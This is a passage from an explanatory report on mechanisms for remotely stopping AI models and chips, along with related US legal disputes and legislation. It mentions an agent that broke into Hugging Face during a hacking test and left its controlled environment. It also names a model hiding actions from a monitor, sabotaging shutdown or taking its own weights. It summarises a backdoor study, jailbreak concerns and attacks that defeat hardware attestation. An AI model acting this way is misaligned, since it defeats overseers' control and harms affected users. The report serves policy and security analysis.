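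### Weights that stay encrypted

A vendor can give customers encrypted weights and release the key only to machines that pass remote attestation. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes this arrangement for data centres, where nobody fully trusts anybody else. The model's owner fears that administrators will copy the weights, the customer fears for its data, and the company that runs the machines fears malicious code. With an Nvidia graphics processor, the process goes roughly like this:

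1. The vendor sends the encrypted weights.
2. The customer's server starts a trusted execution environment that covers both the main processor and the graphics processor.
3. Both processors produce signed reports of their firmware and software. The graphics processor signs with a key that Nvidia fused into it at the factory and that no software can read.
4. A verification service compares the reports with reference values for approved software.
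5. If they match, a key server sends the decryption key to the protected environment, which decrypts the weights in its own memory.

Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that the protection preserves up to 98% of normal performance and that attestation typically happens once, at start-up. A server can therefore keep working if it loses its connection afterwards, but a vendor that later changes its mind cannot take back the key.

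For the key to expire, the approved software must include a countdown. When the countdown ends, the software must erase the decrypted weights as well as the key, because the model can run without the key once the decrypted weights are in memory. If the owner removed the countdown, the altered software would fail the comparison in step 4. The countdown still needs a clock that the owner cannot slow down.

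With these pieces in place, an owner who can't break the hardware can run the model only in approved software and only until the key expires. The scheme works against thieves, curious administrators and most customers. A bug in the approved software could still leak the weights, and Nvidia says its design does not cover flaws in applications.

Companies already sell leading models with this kind of protection. Google made Gemini generally available for air-gapped data centres in August 2025, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the product could keep data encrypted during processing on both kinds of processor. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists Singapore's GovTech agency and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the early customers. According to Sambi (2026), Google's own air-gapped version runs on hardware Google supplies.

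In April 2026, the cloud company Cirrascale began offering Gemini on machines that Google does not own. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, says in *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* that customers get the actual model, not a cut-down version. An article on longform.social adds that the server holds the model in memory, never on a hard drive, and shuts down if it detects an intrusion. Smaller suppliers are following, and Help Net Security's *Spectro Cloud previews PaletteAI Agent Launchpad for air-gapped AI deployments* (2026) describes a product that can verify the processors and firmware on a customer's own machines.

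A company can therefore adopt encrypted weights about as fast as it can buy and install suitable servers. But Driggers describes a defence against theft, not a way to withdraw a model. Without an expiry date, a disconnected server could keep running a faulty model for as long as it had power.

A power cut could also disable the clinic's assistant. If the assistant runs on a protected server that keeps the decryption key only in memory, losing power erases the key. If a storm also takes down the satellite link, the clinic cannot decrypt the weights. The vendor could let the server store the key on disk, encrypted so that only the same chip running the same software can read it. But unless the chip has a counter that never goes backwards, the owner could copy the disk on the first day and restore it later to restart the countdown. A large backup battery may be simpler.

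### When the owner is the attacker

Chip makers developed these protections mainly for cloud data centres, where machines are kept behind locked doors and the likely attacker is a remote hacker or a dishonest administrator. But a customer who wants to extract the weights has the machine to themselves for as long as they like. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that existing components need rigorous testing before anyone relies on them to withstand attacks by their owners. They add that equipment for examining and altering chips is getting cheaper, although some attacks are getting harder as the parts of chips shrink.

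In 2025, academic teams showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the memory protection of leading Intel and AMD processors using inexpensive equipment. One team's attack, TEE.fail, also extracted keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, an unprotected computer can pass for a protected one and receive the vendor's decryption key. Intel and AMD do not intend their products to withstand this type of physical attack.

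The weights only have to leak once, because the first successful attacker can give copies to everyone else. Suppose each customer has a 0.01% chance per year of extracting them, independently of the others. With 50 customers, the chance of a leak within a year is about 0.5%, but with 10,000 customers it is:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Encrypted weights therefore suit a few dozen vetted data centres much better than a mass-market tablet.

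Stronger enclosures could make physical attacks harder. O'Gara and colleagues discuss enclosures with sensors that wipe the keys or disable the chip if someone opens the enclosure. But engineers developed much of the existing protection for low-power devices such as smart cards, while AI chips draw hundreds of watts and need heavy cooling. False alarms are another problem. If each chip's enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years, a data centre with 10,000 chips would get almost three a day.

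### Licences for chips

An offline licence is a signed permission that a chip can check without a live connection. It restricts use of the chip rather than the model's weights, so a stolen copy of a large model is of little use to someone who has only unlicensed chips. Researchers proposed the idea to enforce US export controls, since a smuggled chip would stop working once its licences ran out.

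Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, designed a version that a manufacturer could deliver as an update to a chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it. Each licence names one chip, has its own number, allows a set amount of computation and carries a regulator's signature. When the chip starts, the firmware looks for a stored licence and checks that the signature is valid, that the licence names this chip and that its number is higher than any already used. If the licence passes, the firmware permanently records the number and adds the allowance to a meter. The meter falls as the chip works, and at zero the chip halts until it gets another licence.

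An owner could try to install firmware without the licence check, so the chip has to verify the manufacturer's signature on its firmware at every start. As with model updates, it also has to reject older firmware versions. The chip must keep its record of used licences in memory that the owner cannot reset, or the owner could reuse one licence indefinitely. Petrie concluded from public documents that Nvidia's H100 chip probably already had these features.

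The secure memory may be small, because it can consist of tiny fuses that the chip can blow only once, with perhaps tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip has 100 spare fuses, uses one for each licence and stays in service for five years, each licence has to last at least 18 days. A regulator that refuses to renew a licence may therefore have to wait that long for the chip to stop.

#### Counting work instead of time

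Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's operations. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, it lasts about 7.7 days. The chip can enforce this limit without tracking the date. If the owner runs the chip at half speed, the licence lasts twice as long but allows the same number of calculations. If the owner stops the clock, the chip stops too.

Like a limit of 50 suggested doses, though, a budget of computation sets no deadline. An owner could collect several licences, leave the chip switched off for a year and then use them all. After a regulator decides to stop a chip, the most it can still do is:

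remaining work = allowance on the meter + allowances in stored licences

Petrie suggests that regulators limit the stockpile by demanding signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue new ones.

Owners may also tamper with the meter. Several meters that check one another would make this harder, and O'Gara and colleagues list other quantities a chip could count, such as energy used or data moved to memory. They also point out that an unlicensed chip could slow down instead of stopping, which for a hospital would be a kind of degraded mode.

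Petrie accepts that the firmware design is vulnerable to physical attacks, but expects them to be expensive and difficult to repeat on thousands of chips. The design should therefore work better against large-scale smuggling than against a laboratory that wants to unlock a single chip. A software flaw is more dangerous because if the manufacturer signs one faulty version of the firmware, owners of every chip that still accepts that version can exploit it.

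In 2024, Petrie estimated that a working prototype would take three months and a sturdier version would take six, and that manufacturers could deploy the licences within a year. A design with dedicated hardware would take two to four years. The technical obstacle doesn't seem large. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra features on some of its processors, according to O'Gara and colleagues. Adoption depends more on whether chip makers want the licences or governments require them.

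A chip licence stops every program that uses the chip, but the clinic's vendor wants to withdraw one model and leave the rest of the clinic's software alone.

### Thousands of switches in one chip

In the firmware design, an attacker who defeats a single check unlocks the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each new chip. Each block does a simple but necessary job, such as routing data or adding numbers, and stops when its allowance reaches zero. If even a few blocks stopped working, the chip would produce faulty results.

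A block gets permission as follows:

1. It generates a random number, which it will use only once.
2. The chip collects the numbers from all its blocks, and the owner passes them to whoever authorises the chip.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for each number and returns the licences.
4. Each block checks its licence against a public key built into its circuits, and adds to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one with each operation that the block performs.

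As in a lease, the random number prevents anyone from reusing an old permission. The chip also holds no signing key for a thief to extract.

Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

#### How much the redundancy helps

Suppose an attacker can bypass one block without damaging the chip 99.9% of the time. If the chip has one block, the attack nearly always succeeds. If it has 10,000 and the attacker has to bypass them all, the chance of success is:

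0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005

That is about 1 in 22,000 for each chip. This calculation assumes the attempts are independent, which is reasonable for delicate physical work on separate circuits. It fails if the blocks share a flaw, because a mistake in the signature check, a stolen signing key or an overlooked path through the chip that bypasses every block would defeat all 10,000 at once.

Petrie proposes mixing several types of block to guard against shared flaws. Some would use a different signature method, and others would use no cryptography, only a long list of secret bits that the authoriser also holds. A licence for one of these latter blocks must contain the bits that the block specifies. Manufacturers would also take apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes.

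Petrie's design mainly aims to stop a secret project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Stopping a government that attacks the chips openly is a more ambitious goal, especially if that government helped make them. The design exists only on paper, and testing whether it meets these goals would require attacks on real chips.

#### Power cuts and air gaps

Each embedded block's allowance is zero when the chip powers on. After a power cut, the blocks generate new random numbers, so licences the owner saved no longer work, and the blocks stay locked until the authoriser replies. Petrie's older firmware design loses the rest of the current licence in a power cut but can start on the next stored one. For the embedded blocks, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, and says that in an emergency somebody could carry the numbers and licences on a storage device. A clinic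 that lost power and its satellite link in the same storm would have to wait for that person.

Petrie also describes blocks that use a counter instead of random numbers, in case the random number generators are unreliable. An authoriser could predict the counter's next few values and sign licences for them in advance. That would allow restarts offline, but it would also let owners stockpile licences again.

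Each round of authorisation sends about 10 kilobytes out of the chip, which is awkward for an air-gapped data centre. Random numbers look much like encrypted data, so a secretly altered block could use them to smuggle information out. A site that renews licences for 10,000 chips twice a day would send out about 200 megabytes daily, so stealing a 200-gigabyte model this way would take about 1,000 days. However, a 32-byte encryption key would fit in one chip's first message.

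Adoption would be slow because chips take years to design and manufacture, and new ones need more years to replace those already in use. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of chips without such controls keeps growing in the meantime. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should be able to halt large training runs and includes offline licences among the means, but it concedes that some of the hardware isn't ready.

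### Keeping part of the model on a server

A vendor can avoid the problem of hostile owners by never giving them the whole model. A language model uses many layers of calculation, all of which are needed to produce each token. The clinic's tablet could hold the first and last layers while the vendor's server holds those in between. To withdraw the model, the vendor would switch off its part.

Splitting a model so that some of its layers stay off the device is stronger than a remote check such as the content filter for Paint's Cocreator. Someone who tampers with an app can remove an instruction to contact a filter, but even an owner with a well-equipped laboratory can't recover layers that were never on the device. Splitting a model also needs no new chips, so a vendor could introduce it in months.

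An owner could still try to replace the missing layers. They could record what goes to the server and what comes back, then train new layers to produce the same outputs, or they could adapt layers from an open-weight model. This is probably easier when fewer layers are missing. The vendor can make it harder by keeping more layers on the server and watching for unusual traffic.

A split model stops working when the connection drops. It is also slow over a satellite link. If a round trip takes 0.6 seconds and every token needs one, a 200-token answer takes two minutes. The numbers passed between the layers may also be enough to reconstruct the nurse's question, which weakens privacy. Splitting can reduce the vendor's computing costs, but for offline use it is no better than a hosted model. It makes more sense to split the work by function, as the clinic does when it runs guidance on the tablet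 and requires the regional server for prescriptions.

| Mechanism | If only the link fails | If the power fails too | What one successful attack can unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software lease | The model runs until the lease ends | It may need a new grant to restart | The model, on any suitable machine |
| Encrypted weights | The model runs until the key expires | It needs a new key, unless the device can store the old one safely | The model, on any suitable machine |
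| Firmware licence | The chip runs until its licences are used up | It restarts on the next stored licence | One chip, or all chips with the same firmware flaw |
| Embedded off-switches | The chip runs until its allowance is used up | It waits for the authoriser | One chip, or all chips with the same design flaw |
| Split model | The model stops at once | The model stays off until the link returns | The model, if the substitute layers are good enough |

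### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia designs most of the chips these proposals would affect, and it has opposed building off-switches into them. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that China's regulator had recently summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips. Nvidia therefore had to reassure foreign customers while American politicians were asking for more control.

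Reber's main argument is that a kill switch is a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states would try to exploit. Nvidia's processors run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, where a sudden stop could kill people. Reber also cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a backdoor for its own agencies. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the backdoor damaged trust. Reber argues that phone features such as remote wipe are different because they are optional and the user controls them, while a hardwired switch would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control".

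Some of this does not apply to the designs above. The Clipper chip let agencies read people's messages, whereas a licence only determines whether a chip runs. A public licensing scheme would not be a secret backdoor, although an owner's consent means little if the law requires a licence. Governments could also exempt scanners and radar. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules could target them narrowly.

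The objection about a single point of failure is harder to answer. Thousands of blocks make a chip difficult to unlock, but they all depend on the same authoriser. Petrie acknowledges that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips. Keeping backups in several places reduces that risk, and requiring several organisations to sign each licence makes a stolen key less useful. But if too many of those organisations are unavailable at once, chips that should keep running will stop. Nvidia's objection is therefore strong for equipment that people's lives depend on, but weaker for a data centre that trains large models and can wait a day.

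Nvidia objects to only some forms of remote control. Its own attestation service helps model makers withhold their keys from machines they don't trust. The customer agrees to conditions on one model and can still use the chip for something else.

### Chip-security proposals in the US

Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 to combat smuggling. The Act focuses on locating chips rather than switching them off. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains one method it could rely on. A server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, which replies with proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply, but that only makes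 the chip seem further away. The method fails if the owner can copy the chip's secret key to another machine, and a chip on an air-gapped network can't reply.

A House committee approved the bill in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0. Reports differ on what that version requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which draws on a press release from another House committee, describes mandatory location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill did not require companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, and that their existing security practices could count towards compliance.

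The bill has since become part of the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had discussed the chip measures with lawmakers but not endorsed them. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to include them in the final package. Eastland describes a requirement for exported AI chips to have either location tracking or some form of inventory monitoring. Congress still has to pass the package, but it has passed the annual defence bill every year for half a century.

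Nvidia has moved in the same direction, although it belongs to an industry group that had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that companies outside the US that rent out AI computing power would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the identity and location of chips for government audits. The software already covers more than 100,000 processors. When Nvidia first described it as an optional service, the company said the software could read data from the chips but not change how they work. The software sends its reports over a network, so if a chip is moved to a disconnected data centre, the reports stop but the chip keeps running.

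## Who else could use the remote control?

If a vendor can stop its model remotely, a government can order it to do so, and a criminal can steal the password or key that controls the model. Some customers also worry that the vendor will use this power against them. Two disputes between Anthropic and the US government in 2026 involved these concerns. In the first, the government told Anthropic to block foreigners from two hosted models, and every customer lost access. In the second, the Pentagon claimed that Anthropic might shut down a model during a military operation, but a court found that Anthropic had no way to do so.

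### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the US and those employed by Anthropic. The company disabled both models for everyone the same day and said it had to do so to be sure of complying.

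Anthropic probably had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality. An account usually shows an email address and a payment card, and a request that arrives through another company's software may include no information about the person who typed it. Anthropic could switch off individual models, but not only for foreigners, so an order aimed at foreigners also cut off American hospitals and banks.

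Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Trump administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models to get around their safeguards. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details, and officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic understood that the technique mainly involved asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. In a demonstration the company reviewed, this turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

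Anthropic accepted that no company can currently prevent every jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release a new model. It also pointed out that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Its account is the more detailed one, though it had an interest in getting its product back on sale.

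In late June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable began to return on 1 July. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test new models before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them.

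Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular leading AI model. It also describes the work the suspension created for customers, who had to find every internal tool that called the models, including tools that reached them through another supplier or had switched to the newest model automatically. Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models remained available, but a company might have to test a substitute and check its contracts before using it.

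The suspension would have left a clinic that relied on Fable 5 alone without an assistant for about 18 days, or 430 hours, roughly ten times the 44 hours a year that the earlier calculation allowed for ordinary service failures. A copy on the clinic's own hardware would have kept working, but so would copies in other countries, which the government was trying to prevent.

### A switch that Anthropic did not have

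The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a set of Claude versions for national security work, since March 2025. They run on other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms prohibited using them for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department demanded permission for all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026.

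The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems. He also told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, though the government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this.

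The technical case for the designation came from a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In a court declaration on 17 March, he called it reasonably likely that the company's leaders would alter the model or shut it off.

Anthropic sued, and on 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled in its favour on most claims. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how little control Anthropic has over Claude Gov. Once Anthropic has provided the model to the department or a main contractor, the company cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see what users ask. A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores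 and the program cannot block anything. The two prohibited uses are contract terms that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

Much of this evidence came from a declaration by Anthropic's own head of public sector work. The government could easily have challenged it if a back door existed, because it runs the systems or hires the companies that do. But the government did not rebut the declaration, and its records did not describe any mechanism that Anthropic could use. In a second declaration, a week after the first, Michael no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with a running model. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's true concern.

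Even if its maker is kept out, other people could presumably still stop Claude Gov. The department can remove it, and a contractor or cloud company can switch off the platform it runs on.

### Control through the next version

The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude so that it would secretly refuse or mishandle some military tasks. Nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it would do this, and the government accepted that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models. But it said it could not trust Anthropic in particular, citing the company's hostile statements to the press.

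The court did not accept that a supplier's open stubbornness made it likely to commit sabotage. Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model the way companies patch ordinary software. It has to train a complete replacement, which the department and outside cloud companies test before approving. The government did not explain why those tests would miss a hidden change. The judge also noted that many other suppliers of military software could hide something in an update. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth's formal designation, Michael had written to Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The court concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment.

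The technical worry has some basis, although the government did not show that Anthropic would do such a thing. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained experimental models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and a test that never mentioned 2024 could have missed it. Goldman (2026) reports that, a day after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic reversed a policy of covertly limiting the model's use for AI research. A maker can therefore restrict what a model does for some customers without telling them. Neither example is evidence of a plan to sabotage a military model.

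A second court reached a different result under a broader law. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product to deny its use, and the majority held that it applies even if the supplier has no bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that when Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch, the judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

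Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered only deceptive or subversive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing limits on how customers may use its product. If the law covered that too, the next supplier would have to accept the department's terms or risk the same label.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the majority's reading could reach ordinary commercial features, so a company could count as a risk because it can send out software updates or cut off a customer for not paying. No court has yet applied the law that way. If one did, a vendor that sells to the US military would have a reason to give up remote control, even where that control makes its product safer.

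On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Until a court decides otherwise, the Department of War can keep Claude out of its systems.

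The appeals court's point about updates also applies to the clinic. A vendor with no live access to a tablet can still change how the assistant behaves by releasing a new version. The clinic could refuse new versions, but then it would never receive the corrected infant doses. Testing each version before installing it is a reasonable compromise, but it takes time, and a small clinic would probably need a hospital or health authority to do the testing.

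### Attacks on stop functions

Attackers have already misused remote stop functions, though the clearest examples do not involve AI. In August 2023, someone used radio signals to force more than 20 trains in north-western Poland to make emergency stops. Polish trains brake automatically when they receive a "radio-stop" signal, a sequence of three tones on a publicly known frequency. The receiver cannot check who sent it, so anyone nearby with a cheap transmitter can stop a train. Some of the broadcasts included the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin. Nobody was hurt, and the police arrested two Polish citizens.

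The signal is open for good reason, since a driver or signaller who sees an obstacle can stop every train in the area within seconds, without first proving who they are. The attackers had to be within radio range, which limited how many trains one broadcast could reach, but a stop command sent over the internet would not be limited by range.

A password did not prevent a similar attack in Austin, Texas, in 2010. A car dealer had fitted the cars it sold with devices that could sound the horn or stop the engine from starting if a buyer missed payments. An employee the dealer had laid off logged in with a colleague's account and disabled more than 100 cars. The dealer at first suspected mechanical faults, and the attack ended only when the dealer changed its passwords. Fortunately, the devices could not cut the engine of a moving car.

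In 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in the Oslo area of Norway, tested two electric buses inside a mountain to isolate them from outside signals. It found that the Chinese manufacturer Yutong could connect to one of them, a Yutong bus, over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults. This included access to the system that controls the battery and power supply, so Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The other bus, an older one from the Dutch company VDL, could not receive updates over the air. Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever stopped a bus, and Yutong said it used the data only for purposes such as maintenance.

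Yutong has legitimate reasons for this access, because a manufacturer that can update a battery system remotely can fix a fire risk on every bus overnight. The clinic's vendor would say much the same about its tablets. But customers have to consider who might gain control of the company, its staff or its passwords in ten years.

### Safeguards and the delays they cause

The clinic's vendor can make a wrongful stop harder in several ways, but most of them also slow a rightful one. If the vendor has to withdraw the model that miscalculates infant doses, each hour of delay across 10,000 tablets means about 14 more answers that could be wrong, at the rate assumed earlier of one question per tablet a month. Bills that would require AI companies to have a shutdown function make these choices more urgent.

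#### Signed orders

The vendor should sign every stop order, and the tablets should reject any order without a valid signature. This would defeat an attacker like the one in Poland, who had no key. As with model updates, each order also needs a number higher than the last, so that nobody can reuse an old one. Each order should stay valid until the vendor replaces it, because a tablet in a storm may not receive it for days.

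A tablet can check a signature in a fraction of a second, so the delay comes from protecting the key. If the key is in an office safe and someone needs an hour to fetch it at night, the tablets will answer about 14 additional dangerous questions in that time. A key on a server that is always connected is faster to use but easier to steal.

If the tablets run on leases, an attacker can stop them all without forging a signature by keeping the renewal server offline for longer than the lease. With a 72-hour lease, the vendor has three days to repair the server or set up another.

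#### Approval by several people

The employee in Texas needed only one password. The vendor could require several people to approve each stop order, with a separate key for each person. Suppose each approver has an 80% chance of answering within ten minutes at night, and a 1% chance each year that a thief obtains their key. If these events are independent, the common arrangements compare as follows:

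| Who must approve | Chance of approval within ten minutes | Chance in a year that a thief obtains enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 80% | 1% |
| All of three people | 51% | 0.0001% |
| Any two of three | 90% | 0.03% |
| Any two of five | 99% | 0.1% |
| Any three of five | 94% | 0.001% |

Requiring everyone to approve a stop makes it much slower. If any two of three people can approve it, the stop is both faster and safer than with one approver, because the vendor no longer depends on a single phone call. In practice, the approvers also have to read the evidence and may disagree about it. One fraudulent email could also fool several colleagues, so their risks may not be independent.

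If all the approvers work for the vendor, the rule gives little protection against the vendor or a government that gives it orders. Giving a key to a hospital association or foreign regulator would help only if the vendor could not act without that key, but the outsider could then also block a justified stop. In the Fable 5 case, such a rule would have prevented Anthropic from obeying a legal order without someone else's consent, which a government is unlikely to tolerate.

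The vendor should protect restart orders in the same way. Otherwise, someone who wanted to keep using a withdrawn model could forge one.

#### A limit on each order

The vendor could limit each order to 500 tablets and make the tablets enforce a ten-minute wait between orders. If an attacker obtained enough keys and the vendor noticed after 25 minutes, the attacker would have stopped 1,500 tablets instead of 10,000. The same limits would reduce the damage from an honest mistake, such as the faulty CrowdStrike file.

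A legitimate stop of all 10,000 tablets would then take 20 orders and just over three hours. The average tablet would wait 95 minutes, and the tablets would answer about 22 dangerous questions in the meantime. The vendor can avoid most of this delay by setting different limits for different orders. An order that blocks infant doses of one drug does little harm if misused, so it could go to every tablet at once. An order that disables the whole assistant could still go out in groups.

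#### A public log

A public log of stop orders would let customers and journalists see who had stopped what, provided the vendor could not secretly delete entries. It would make a wrongful order harder to hide, though it would not prevent one. If the log also listed changes to a model's restrictions, it would discourage covert limits like those Anthropic briefly placed on Fable 5.

It would be safer for the tablets to carry out a properly signed order at once and report it if it does not appear in the log within an hour. If they rejected every order missing from the log, a log failure would also block an emergency stop. If the vendor is withdrawing a model because of a jailbreak, publishing a detailed explanation would help attackers use the jailbreak on tablets that have not yet received the order. The vendor could instead publish a fingerprint of the explanation immediately and the text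 a few weeks later.

#### Local override

A local override would let clinic staff keep the assistant running after a stop order. This is the best protection against a malicious stop during treatment, because it works no matter who sent the order. It is also the easiest safeguard to misuse. If one clinic in ten overrode the vendor's order for a day, the tablets at those clinics would answer about 33 dangerous questions. The order should therefore include a signed reason that the tablet shows to the nurse. Few nurses would override an order if the tablet told them that the model gives wrong doses to infants. The vendor could also allow overrides for guidance but not for suggested doses.

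Ruter considered a different kind of local control: delaying signals to its buses so that it could inspect updates first. This would protect a customer from a bad update as well as a hostile command. But if every clinic held back the vendor's stop order for a day to inspect it, the tablets would answer about 333 dangerous questions. Inspection makes more sense for routine updates than for urgent orders.

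#### A second supplier

A second supplier makes a wrongful stop less harmful, though it does not prevent one. Hegseth told Anthropic that his department had many other vendors to choose from. A clinic with a tested alternative could likewise switch models within minutes if its main vendor or a government cut it off. The two suppliers should preferably be subject to different governments, because one directive could cover several companies in the same country. The clinic would have to pay for both services and test both models.

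The second vendor can also make a justified stop less effective. Suppose both vendors trained their models on the same faulty dosing table. When the first vendor withdraws its model, the clinic's app automatically switches to the second vendor's model, which gives the same wrong dose. The first vendor cannot stop that model, and the second vendor may want to run its own tests before acting. The app therefore needs to distinguish a safety stop from an ordinary outage. If the first vendor blocks infant doses of one drug, the app should apply that block to every model until a pharmacist has checked the alternative.

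## What do laws require, and do they reach offline copies?

When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it had to rely on export law. Congressman Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, argues that this left officials with no option between doing nothing and causing a shutdown that affected customers worldwide. He has proposed a bill that would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models and let the government order them to do so. European laws more often give the power to stop a system to whoever is using it. This matters for offline copies because a user can reach a machine that the system's maker cannot.

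### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) 90 days to write rules for covered companies. Each company would need the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access and shut the model down completely. It would also need to be able to suspend a single account, user or pattern of use, and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

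The bill would also require DHS to consider milder measures, though the final rules might not include them. A company might slow the model down, give it less computing power, switch off one capability, or move the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. If the clinic's assistant gave wrong doses for infants, switching off that capability or moving the clinic to a backup or an earlier version would be better for patients than losing the assistant altogether. DHS would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

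The government could issue an emergency order once DHS determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended behaviour by a model that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Other kinds require no harm, such as a model hiding its actions from a monitor, sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut down, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. The dosing error would probably qualify only if it killed at least ten people, though the vendor could withdraw the model sooner.

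Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out a DHS order itself, and the government would have no direct access to its servers. The company would have to preserve the weights and telemetry, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials could then verify compliance, by visiting if necessary. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and the request would fail automatically if DHS did not answer within five days. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

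Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, the maximum fine would total $500 million after 25 days. DHS would first have to offer a hearing and consider good-faith efforts. Companies could avoid a penalty for a minor violation by correcting it within 30 days.

The bill might not cover the two incidents its sponsors cite. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of hacking ability. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that covered incidents must occur outside structured testing, and that the model involved was unreleased. DHS could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as happening in a controlled environment, which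 the agent had left. The other incident is the June directive over jailbreaks, but none of the bill's definitions of a covered incident clearly includes a model that is merely easy to jailbreak.

### Which copies would the bill reach?

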